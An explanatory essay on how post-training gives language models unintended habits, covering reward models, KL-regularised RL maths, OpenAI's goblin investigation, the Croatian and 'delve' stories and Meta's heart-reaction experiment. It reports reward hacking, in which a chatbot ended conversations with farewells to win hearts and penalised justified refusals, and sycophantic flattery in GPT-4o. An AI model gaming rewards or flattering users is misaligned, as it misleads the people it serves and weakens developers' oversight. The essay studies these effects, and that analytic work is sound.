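# Unexpected quirks in AI models as signs of hidden training effects

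## How post-training gives a model habits nobody asked for

Language models sometimes acquire habits that their developers never intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. ChatGPT also tired Chinese-speaking users by repeating the assurance "I will catch you steadily", as Futurism reported in 2026. *Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, repeats a "popular story", which may be untrue, that GPT stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users had voted down too many of its answers.

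Most such habits do no harm. They interest people who work on AI safety because the training that produced them may also have changed the model in less visible ways, so an odd habit might be a harmless warning of a more serious problem. Whether these habits can be used as warnings depends on how they arise, and therefore on how companies make chatbots.

Training a language model begins with pre-training. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Post-training is all the training that follows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares a model from each stage on the prompt "The president of the united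 states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush and then rambled on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

### Imitation first, then scores

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains ChatGPT. It first applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a base model, using ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

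SFT uses the same next-token prediction as pre-training, but the text now consists of questions with good answers. Lambert explains that the developer usually counts only the answer's tokens in the training loss, so the model learns to write replies and not to predict questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mainly from human writers. Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly the output of other models such as GPT-4o. Because every token in the answer is a target, SFT teaches the model an example's mannerisms as well as its substance. If the model that wrote the examples overused a word, the new model learns to overuse it too.

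In the RL stage, the model writes several answers (called rollouts) to a prompt, and one or more reward signals score them. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward signal is any source of scores, such as a mechanical check of whether a piece of code runs. OpenAI lists signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour and whether users like the answers, and says each signal "has its quirks".

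The weights given to the reward signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest arrangement, the total reward is a weighted sum, so adding a new signal reduces the others' share of the total even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI believes this kind of dilution helped make its April 2025 update to GPT-4o excessively flattering.

### What a reward model learns from people's choices

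Nobody can pay people to read every rollout. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and let it do the scoring. The usual training data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a record of which answer the rater preferred. The standard method, which takes its name from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) and assumes that

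P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen.

The record of a rater's choice doesn't include the reason for it. Suppose raters prefer longer answers because they tend to contain more information. A reward model can fit those choices by scoring information, or by scoring length, which is much easier to detect. If it scores length, it is a correlated signal, meaning a reward signal that favours a feature because the feature tends to accompany what the designers meant to reward. The goblins had a related origin. A signal meant to encourage a playful personality gave higher scores to answers with creatures in them.

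Reward models routinely rely on surface features when they score answers. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on removing such biases, names length, politeness and formatting as examples. It also cites RM-Bench, a benchmark with a hard setting in which style no longer helps to identify the better answer. Many reward models did hardly better than chance in that setting, although in ordinary use style and quality often do go together.

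Reward models can also favour or penalise the style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested for this by measuring how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a baseline drawn from several, then comparing that figure with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some individual language models. A developer could therefore train a model towards the mannerisms of another company's chatbot without intending to.

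### How a slight advantage becomes a habit

A correlation of 0.2 sounds too weak to change anyone's prose. The mathematics of RL shows why it can. In the standard formulation, which Lambert derives in full, training looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the model's probability of answering x with y. The reward for that answer is r(x, y), and E is the average over prompts and the model's answers. The starting model, usually the one produced by SFT, is π₀. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote. The number β sets the size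 of the penalty for moving away from π₀, so a smaller β lets training change the model more to increase reward.

The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Z(x) only rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to one.

Suppose a starting model uses a creature metaphor in one answer in a hundred, and a scorer gives such answers 0.2 more than otherwise equal ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, this is a weak preference, equivalent to a rater picking the creature answer 55 times in 100 instead of 50. The formula multiplies the odds of a creature metaphor by exp(0.2/β), so the same preference has a larger effect when β is smaller. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and the share of answers with creature metaphors rises from 1% to 7%. With β at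 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the share is 36%. With β at 0.02, the factor exceeds 22,000 and almost every answer contains a creature metaphor.

A small bonus for answers with creatures steadily pushes up the rate of creatures because it recurs on prompt after prompt, whereas scoring errors that fall at random on answers with and without creatures do not push the rate in any particular direction. The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so RL can only amplify phrases that the model already had some chance of producing, however small.

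Real training runs approach the exact solution through many small, noisy updates and stop before reaching it. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during a run. Until recently, most discussion of these pressures was qualitative.

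### One score for the whole answer

The reward r(x, y) scores the whole answer, but the update acts on individual tokens. A common method samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is the rollout's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A high-scoring answer may contain a few words that earned the score among stock phrases and unsupported remarks. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a uniform positive advantage reinforces them all equally.

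Training can also reinforce an error when the rest of the answer is good. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) notes that when a model is trained on several rewards at once, the penalty for an error spreads over the whole response, where credit from the other rewards can outweigh it. In one example, a database query reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone". The paper proposes running the finished answer through the model twice, with and without the information behind one reward, and assigning that reward's credit mainly to the tokens whose predicted probabilities change.

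Over many rollouts, much of the misplaced credit cancels out. A phrase that doesn't affect the score appears in poor answers about as often as in comparable good ones, so the updates make it less likely about as often as they make it more likely. Some effect of chance remains because training runs are finite. But if a phrase does affect the score, even slightly, the updates keep pushing its likelihood in the same direction.

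Dividing by the standard deviation can make that push strong. Suppose eight rollouts are all correct, and four contain a cheerful phrase that adds 0.02 to their score. Those four score 0.92 and the others score 0.90, so the average is 0.91, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if four rollouts were right and scored 1 and four were wrong and scored 0. Once a model has mastered a type of question, small differences in style can therefore be reinforced as strongly as correctness was before.

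### Over-optimisation

Any reward signal only approximates what the developer wants. Training too hard on it can lead to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores even on new prompts, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

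He illustrates the effect with a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against the first and used the second as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The check was lenient, because both reward models had learned from the same kind of data and would have shared any bias common to the raters.

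Lambert lists stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!", hedging and constant apology as signs of over-optimisation in early chatbots. More severely over-optimised models may repeat themselves, fill their text with special characters or switch languages. He writes that it is an open question which training errors cause which symptoms.

A habit can also take hold well before quality starts to fall, because a reward signal that correlates with the habit reinforces it from the first update. The reward signal misses some habits altogether, because it ordinarily scores one answer at a time. "I will catch you steadily" may be a fine thing to tell one distressed person, but the problem is that thousands of people read it every day, which cannot be seen in any single answer. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Max Spero, a co-founder of the AI-text detector Pangram, said that developers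 do not know how to express that a good piece of writing stops being good at the tenth repetition.

### What counts as a quirk

A quirk, as the term is used here, is a stable, unintended habit that training has put into the model's weights, whether or not it does harm. Stability has to be measured as a rate over many answers, because language models choose their words partly at random and a single mention of a goblin could be chance. Calling a habit unintended requires some knowledge of what the designers wanted. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage flattery, for example, so flattery in those models counts as unintended. Whether a habit is in the weights needs testing, because at least three other things look much the same to someone who sees only the model's answers.

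A fault in the system that runs a model can look like a quirk of the model itself. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish, as Gizmodo reported in *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to a change meant to improve the service. Language models handle tokens as numbers, and the change led the system to pick slightly wrong ones. The inference kernels, the low-level routines that do the model's arithmetic, gave incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. The test for such a fault is to run the same weights on a system known to work, where a quirk will persist but a serving fault will not. Outsiders, who cannot move the weights, can look at the timing. In this case, the gibberish began without a new model and stopped without any retraining.

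A quirk can also come from the system prompt, a text that the developer places ahead of the conversation and the user normally does not see. A chatbot that talks like a pirate may have instructions to do so. To check, one can ask the same questions with and without the system prompt and count how often the quirk appears. OpenAI did this for the goblins during training and found that mentions of them increased in both conditions. Without such a comparison, an observer can easily guess wrong. When Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), many people blamed its RL training, but Lambert argues that deployment settings such as the system prompt contributed to such refusals. An observer can also miss a trained habit, because an instruction can hide it while it remains in the weights. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt to make GPT-4o less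 flattering, which mitigated much of the problem, but then withdrew the model anyway.

A habit that already appears in pre-training text is the hardest to trace to post-training. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports on a study of epanorthosis, the rhetorical figure in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Orators used it in antiquity, and any large collection of human writing will contain plenty of it. Finding it in a base model's output therefore does little to show whether post-training strengthened the habit, especially since RL works largely by choosing among things the model can already do. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL can steer different problems towards different strategies, all of which were present in the pre-training data. The test is to compare how often the figure appears before and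 after post-training, on the same material. Because base models do not reliably answer questions, both models should be given the opening lines of an answer to continue. A third count, taken after SFT and before RL, shows which stage raised the rate. The study Dolan describes found early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. Copying human habits would not be expected to produce that unevenness, but only the before-and-after comparison could show that post-training caused it.

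Even that count is becoming less reliable, because developers pre-train new models on the web, which now holds a great deal of text by chatbots. A base model may have picked up a phrase from an earlier chatbot. In that case, the new model's habit comes from pre-training, though it began as a quirk in the old model's post-training.

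## Lost Croatian, British spellings and the people who rate answers

Training strengthens whatever earns a higher score, so a model's habits can depend on who does the scoring. In one anecdote, a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users gave it too many thumbs-down. In another, a chatbot began using British spellings, probably because of the people who wrote or rated its training answers. Both anecdotes are plausible, but their original sources are unknown.

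### Where the stories come from

For now, the Croatian story is hearsay. Web searches for an account by someone who worked on the model, such as a social media post by an OpenAI employee, found only the article by Ciklopea, which appeared around 2025 and credits the story to "the AI community". The article is mainly about the trouble that chatbots have with South Slavic languages, and its two sentences on the anecdote give no model version, date or name. A first-hand account may still exist where search engines don't reach.

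The British-spelling story is even less well documented. Searches found no written source for it, so there is no model, date or diagnosis to examine.

It is also unclear whether a model that has "stopped speaking Croatian" would answer in English, refuse to answer, or mix in Serbian. Ciklopea's examples are of mixing, such as "Dragi korisnik, vaš račun je zatvoren zbog техничких razloga" ("Dear user, your account is closed for technical reasons"), a Croatian sentence with one word in Serbian Cyrillic. The article attributes such mixtures to scarce training data and the similarity of the two languages, neither of which involves ratings. Models also mix languages in their reasoning text, which Croatian users can hardly have caused. Someone who noticed a chatbot's Croatian getting worse may have seen an ordinary weakness, and the thumbs-down explanation may have come later.

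Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast in July 2025 that it trains the model to answer in ways that would draw more thumbs-up. It is less clear when this began. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that an update to GPT-4o the month before had included a new reward signal based on thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, took this to be the first additional reward of that kind, as does *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary that quotes him. If they are right, the Croatian story describes either that update, which OpenAI began to roll back after three days, or some earlier and less direct use of thumbs data, such as choosing answers for fine-tuning. Lowe thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

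### What a low rating leaves open

If Croatian users really did press thumbs-down more often, the answers they got may have been worse, as Ciklopea's examples suggest. Or Croatian users may have been harsher graders, since rating habits can differ between countries. A developer would want to improve the model's Croatian in the first case and ignore the difference in ratings in the second. It would probably not want the model to switch to English in either case.

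Training can still reward switching languages. Nearly everyone who writes to a chatbot in Croatian or English gets an answer in the same language, so the data contain very few Croatian prompts with English answers, which would help separate the effect of the user from the effect of the answer's language. Statisticians call this problem confounding, meaning that two possible causes occur together so consistently that it is impossible to tell from the data which one is at work.

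A simple model of the ratings makes the problem exact. Let

log-odds of a thumbs-up = a + b · (prompt is Croatian) + c · (answer is Croatian),

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they are the scale on which reward models usually give their scores. The number b stands for the harshness of Croatian users, and c for a dislike of Croatian answers. If prompt and answer always share a language, the two brackets are always equal, and the data determine only the sum b + c. A reward model that attributes the whole gap to the users fits the ratings exactly as well as one that attributes it all to the language of the answers.

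If the whole gap comes from b, every rollout for a Croatian prompt scores lower by the same amount, whatever language it is in. The group's average falls by that amount too, so the advantages do not change. The exact solution for reinforcement learning gives the same result, because a term that depends only on the prompt multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by exp(b/β), and the rescaling by Z(x) removes this factor. Harsh graders alone therefore cannot teach a model to stop using Croatian. If some of the gap comes from c, however, an English answer to a Croatian prompt outscores an equally good Croatian one, and training moves the model towards English.

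The ratings do not prevent this second error. A plain regression that penalises b² + c² to keep its coefficients small would split the gap in half, since an even split has the smallest sum of squares. A large neural reward model might not do the same. It usually starts from a language model trained on many conversations in which people tend to reply in the language they were addressed in, so it may keep some tendency to score matching languages higher. The few exceptions in the data could also skew its scores. A Croatian who asks for an English cover letter may well be pleased to get one, which would look like evidence that Croatians like English answers.

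### A worked example

In an invented example, users approve of 80% of English answers and 60% of equally good Croatian ones. The odds of approval are 4 to 1 for English and 1.5 to 1 for Croatian. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.39 and 0.41, a difference of 0.98.

Suppose half of the gap, 0.49, is due to how the reward model scores the answer's language. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers Croatian prompts in Croatian 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. With β at 0.1, training to the exact solution divides those odds by exp(0.49/0.1), or about 135. The new odds are 0.73 to 1, so the chatbot answers in Croatian only about 42% of the time and in English the rest, even though users didn't ask for English.

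The result depends heavily on the split. The Croatian share stays at about 90% if the reward model attributes only a quarter of the gap to the answer's language, but drops to about 0.5% if it attributes the whole gap. The starting share also matters. A chatbot that began by answering in Croatian 99.9% of the time would still do so 88% of the time with the even split.

Other reward signals can weaken the effect or reverse it. If thumbs count for a tenth of their full weight in the reward, the advantage of English shrinks from 0.49 to 0.049, and the Croatian share falls from 99% to no lower than 98%. Another signal that penalised answers in the wrong language by more than 0.049 would then push the model back towards Croatian.

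The error would also tend to produce the data needed to correct it. Once Croatians get English answers they did not ask for, many will presumably press thumbs-down, which will give the developer ratings for the missing combination of Croatian prompt and English answer. A reward model retrained on these ratings could learn that the switch is unpopular. The habit would last if the developer did not retrain, or if the Croatians gave up and started writing in English. So the mechanism is sound, but a complete loss of Croatian would require a heavily weighted thumbs signal at a company where nobody was checking the model's Croatian.

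A developer can avoid the problem of harsh graders by asking people to compare two answers to the same prompt. A harsh user marks both answers down, so the harshness cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If both answers are in Croatian, any penalty on the language cancels too, so the comparison doesn't train the reward model to penalize Croatian. A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can subtract each language's average rating before training, although this also hides any real difference in quality between the languages.

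### What Meta's chatbot learned from hearts

An experiment at Meta shows how training on users' reactions changes a chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to an answer by pressing and holding it.

The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often were more likely to return. With several other features of a user's first day held constant, a rise of ten percentage points in that day's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers assembled a million messages and oversampled those with hearts to make up 10% of the set. They then trained a reward model to predict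 whether a message would get a heart, given the message and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a heart rates a single answer without comparing it to another, so the reward model can attribute a heart to the answer when it was really due to the user or the moment.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live tests. But nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on the reward model, so the test could not show what would happen when a model learned to do so.

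The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on the hearts reward. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and those for the hearts reward came from real users. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

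| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The moderate version's gain is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can send many.

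The trained versions got their extra hearts mainly by changing their tone. They became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They also learned to say goodbye, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version started to end conversations that nobody wanted to end. When a user sent a series of gibberish messages, it answered each one with a farewell. In another example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

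This is the same kind of confounding as in the Croatian case. A contented user who is about to leave causes both the farewell and the heart, and the reward model gives the farewell some of the credit. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, though they had not yet tried this. That should keep "bye" where the user expects the conversation to end and remove the incentive to repeat it.

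The size of the change shows why the invented Croatian figures shouldn't be taken literally. At a weight of 0.1, the odds of "bye" rose by a factor of 2.8. In the exact solution, tripling the weight would cube that factor, and about 14% of answers would contain the word, but the actual figure was 2.8%. Meta's method of learning from the best of four answers does not follow the exact formula, and the run stopped long before it could approach the exact solution.

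Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking, meaning obvious tricks for raising the score, only in the aggressive version. Someone reading a sample of the moderate version's conversations might have noticed only a cheerful tone. Counting words and questions would have given an earlier warning, because the moderate version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

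Rewarding hearts encouraged the harmless goodbyes, but it also discouraged justified refusals. Users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to refusals that were right. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the effect. Safety scores still slipped in both trained versions. Noticing the goodbyes would not have revealed the problem with refusals, but it would have given a reason to check what else the hearts were rewarding.

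Answer length, however, changed by no more than 2%, because the researchers had made sure beforehand that the hearts model had little preference for long or short answers. They could take this precaution because length bias was already a well-known weakness of reward models.

### British spellings

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes differences in how generously people rate, but not differences in taste. If most raters prefer one word to another, the comparisons will reflect that preference. Raters who write "colour" could in principle teach a chatbot to write it too.

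Supervised fine-tuning could explain British spelling more simply, though. Suppose that 30% of the example answers use British spelling and the prompts give no hint which spelling to use. A model that learns to predict those answers does best by writing "colour" about 30% of the time. This can happen without anyone preferring British spelling, as long as some of the people who wrote the examples grew up with it.

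Raters have less influence on spelling. They can reward "colour" only when it appears in an answer they see, which is rare if the model almost always writes "color". Most raters probably also choose between two answers based on content. Even if they slightly favoured British spelling, "colour" would stay fairly rare unless β was very small, as with the creature metaphors.

A chatbot can also switch to British spellings without any change to its weights if the system prompt or the user's messages contain them. A test for a trained habit would have to keep both free of words that are spelled differently in Britain and the United States.

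What is known about ChatGPT suggests that it tended towards American spelling instead. BAIR blog's *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) presents a study of how the chatbot treats different varieties of English. By one summary, it often answered prompts in British spelling with American spelling. If so, American spelling was then such a strong default that even a direct cue often failed to change it. An unprompted switch to British spelling would have surprised a great many American users, and it is a little odd that none of them seems to have left a record that a search can find. Most likely, the switch was slight, it happened in a model the public never used, or the story was exaggerated as people retold it.

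### "Delve" and the dialect of the raters

Word choice provides better evidence than spelling. After ChatGPT's release, "delve" became far more common in scientific writing, along with words such as "intricate" and "underscore". A popular explanation is the raters' dialect. AI companies have hired many raters in African countries. According to this explanation, "delve" is more common in formal Nigerian English than in American English, and the raters rewarded the English they knew.

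Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts probably comes from researchers' use of chatbots, and investigated why models overuse them. They found no evidence that the models' architecture, the choice of algorithm or the training data caused the overuse. Their comparison of models was consistent with learning from human feedback playing a part. They also ran an exploratory online study with human participants, but its results were less clear. Participants may have reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words, so "delve" may not be a good example of the whole group.

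Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), came closer to a causal test. Working with Meta's Llama, Juzek and Ward developed a procedure for finding words that learning from human feedback may have made more frequent. They then imitated the rating stage by asking people to choose between variants of a text. Participants systematically preferred variants containing some of these words, which is good evidence that human choices can produce the overuse.

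People from anywhere might pick the version with "intricate" in it because it sounds more learned in a quick comparison, so a preference for that version is not evidence about dialect. To support the dialect explanation, researchers would have to give the same pairs of texts to raters from several countries and find that those from the suspected region favoured the overused words more strongly than the rest. If the explanation is right, the chatbot's answers should also contain other features of that regional English, not only a few bookish verbs.

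The study on the BAIR blog makes it seem unlikely that raters passed on their whole dialect to the model. According to the study, people who speak varieties of English not recognised as standard may have trouble making ChatGPT understand them, and some of its answers were stereotyping or demeaning. Raters may still have passed on a few formal words they favoured when judging formal prose, but this remains a conjecture until someone compares raters by region.

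Chinese users' complaints suggest another way for raters to narrow a chatbot's vocabulary. Besides promising to catch people steadily, ChatGPT tells its Chinese users "砍一刀", which Futurism, drawing on reporting by Wired, translates as "help me cut it once" or "slash the price". The phrase is advertising copy from Pinduoduo, a Chinese shopping platform. Wired suggests the cause is mode collapse, in which a model settles on a few favourite outputs and neglects the many others, and traces this to a bias in the people who train the models. The slogan isn't part of any dialect, and the model most likely picked it up from the web. If human ratings then made it common, raters may simply have favoured a familiar phrase over the many less familiar ones that would have worked as well.

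## Goblins: a reward for one personality that changed the whole model

The goblins are the best-documented quirk because OpenAI could search its own usage logs, reward signals and training data, and published what it found on 29 April 2026. The company traced them to Nerdy, one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt do not mention goblins or any other creature. Yet a reward meant to make the model follow this prompt seems to have led it to mention goblins even to users who had never chosen Nerdy.

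### Counting the goblins

The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both to be included in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI was not especially alarmed at the time, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

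A percentage rise doesn't show how often goblins appeared in answers, and OpenAI gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could mean going from 1 answer in 100,000 to 2.75, or from 1% of answers to 2.75%. *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a blog post by andreea, lists the missing absolute rates among the gaps in OpenAI's account, along with the lack of confidence intervals and of any breakdown by type of task.

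With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. The other 97.5% of responses therefore produced 33.3% of the goblins, and dividing each share of goblins by the matching share of responses gives the ratio of the two rates:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78.

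Responses in the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses in other personalities. The absolute rates are missing, but if OpenAI counted each response at most once, the Nerdy rate was at most 100%, so the rate elsewhere was at most about 1.3% (1/78). The true rates were presumably far lower.

OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread mentions of goblins more evenly. Their concentration was a good clue about where to look, but it doesn't prove that a reward caused them. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce whimsical words even in a model never rewarded for them, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the quirkiness. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games. As andreea points out, the internet could have supplied the vocabulary and the reward could have amplified it.

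### A reward that favoured creatures

Because mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next, OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to go through rollouts from reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared how each reward signal had scored answers with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". Comparing within a task matters because some tasks earn higher scores than others regardless of wording.

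The reward signal originally designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. If creature words had made no difference, one would expect about 50%.

The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which the post does not give. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. A fair coin would land heads at least 16 times in 21 flips only about once in 75 attempts, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely by chance. However, OpenAI picked this signal out of several because it stood out, which makes a lucky result somewhat more likely. The percentage also counts only the direction of the difference, so the reward could favour goblins in most datasets by a small or large margin. As the earlier calculation with creature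 metaphors showed, that margin and β together determine whether a habit stays rare or becomes dominant.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the scorer rewarded the word "goblin" itself or a playful tone that happened to bring goblins with it. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "bug" in answers that contain it, then scoring them again. The post reports no such test, and it doesn't specify whether the scorer was a reward model trained on human choices or a language model following written criteria. Reinforcement learning would make goblins more common whether the scorer rewarded the word or the tone, but the remedy would differ. A scorer that rewards one word needs only a small correction, whereas one that rewards whimsy in general will still favour other playful words after the goblins are removed.

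### From one personality to the rest

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so it could explain why Nerdy users saw goblins but not why other users did. OpenAI therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. It concluded that the habit had transferred, meaning that it had spread from the condition where training rewarded it to conditions where training did not.

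Transfer is possible because all the personalities share one set of weights. To choose its next word, a language model computes a score for every candidate and makes each candidate's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If training raises the score of "goblin" by the same amount δ in every context, it multiplies the word's odds by exp(δ) in each one. If that factor is 2, a rate of 2% under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 4%, and a rate of 0.02% without the prompt becomes 0.04%. One would expect a rise by the same proportion in both conditions if training had mostly changed something that all contexts share.

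It also means that the training OpenAI tracked did little to create the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and everything else, because the ratio between two rates doesn't change when both grow by the same factor. Most of the gap must have come from the wording of the prompt, earlier rounds of training, or what Nerdy users like to talk about. The reward raised the rate in both groups, and since the other personalities wrote 39 times as many responses as Nerdy, even their very low rate produced a third of all goblin mentions.

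The two rates could still have risen together without any transfer. If another reward signal that applied to every conversation also slightly favoured creatures, it would have pushed up both rates. This is less likely because OpenAI compared the Nerdy reward with the other signals, and the Nerdy one stood out. A direct test would be to train the same starting model with and without the Nerdy reward, then compare how often each version mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such test. It has shown that the Nerdy reward tended to favour creature words and that mentions rose in step with and without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI infers that the reward caused the rise outside that personality, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

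### Goblins in small models

A later experiment by outside researchers supports part of this account and complicates the rest. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins. They had a model answer ordinary user requests under an instruction to always include a goblin, and kept the answers that complied. They then fine-tuned fresh copies on these answers, each under one fixed system prompt, and measured how often the copies mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others.

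When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the others, and Llama in 60.1% and 50.5%. But when Qwen learned the same habit under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, it mentioned goblins almost only under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points above its average under the others. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise, which influences its behaviour under every other prompt. On this account, training changes the default persona if the training context is close to it, and otherwise mostly changes the persona specific to that context.

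On this evidence, training a model heavily on goblins under a Nerdy prompt is not enough by itself to spread them to the whole model. Something else must have helped in OpenAI's case, and another set of runs from the experiment suggests one possibility. In those runs, Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen on goblins with no system prompt, then trained it further under one of three persona prompts.

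| Goblin training given to Qwen3-4B | Rate under the persona prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% in the last row predates the second stage. The second stage still added about 22 points outside the persona prompt, while the same training on a fresh model added almost nothing there. Once a habit is present in the default persona, later training under a special prompt can strengthen it with or without that prompt. OpenAI's models went through several rounds of training, and use of "goblin" had already increased by GPT-5.1, so Nerdy training may have built on an existing habit. Nobody outside the company can check this without the rates for each model and condition.

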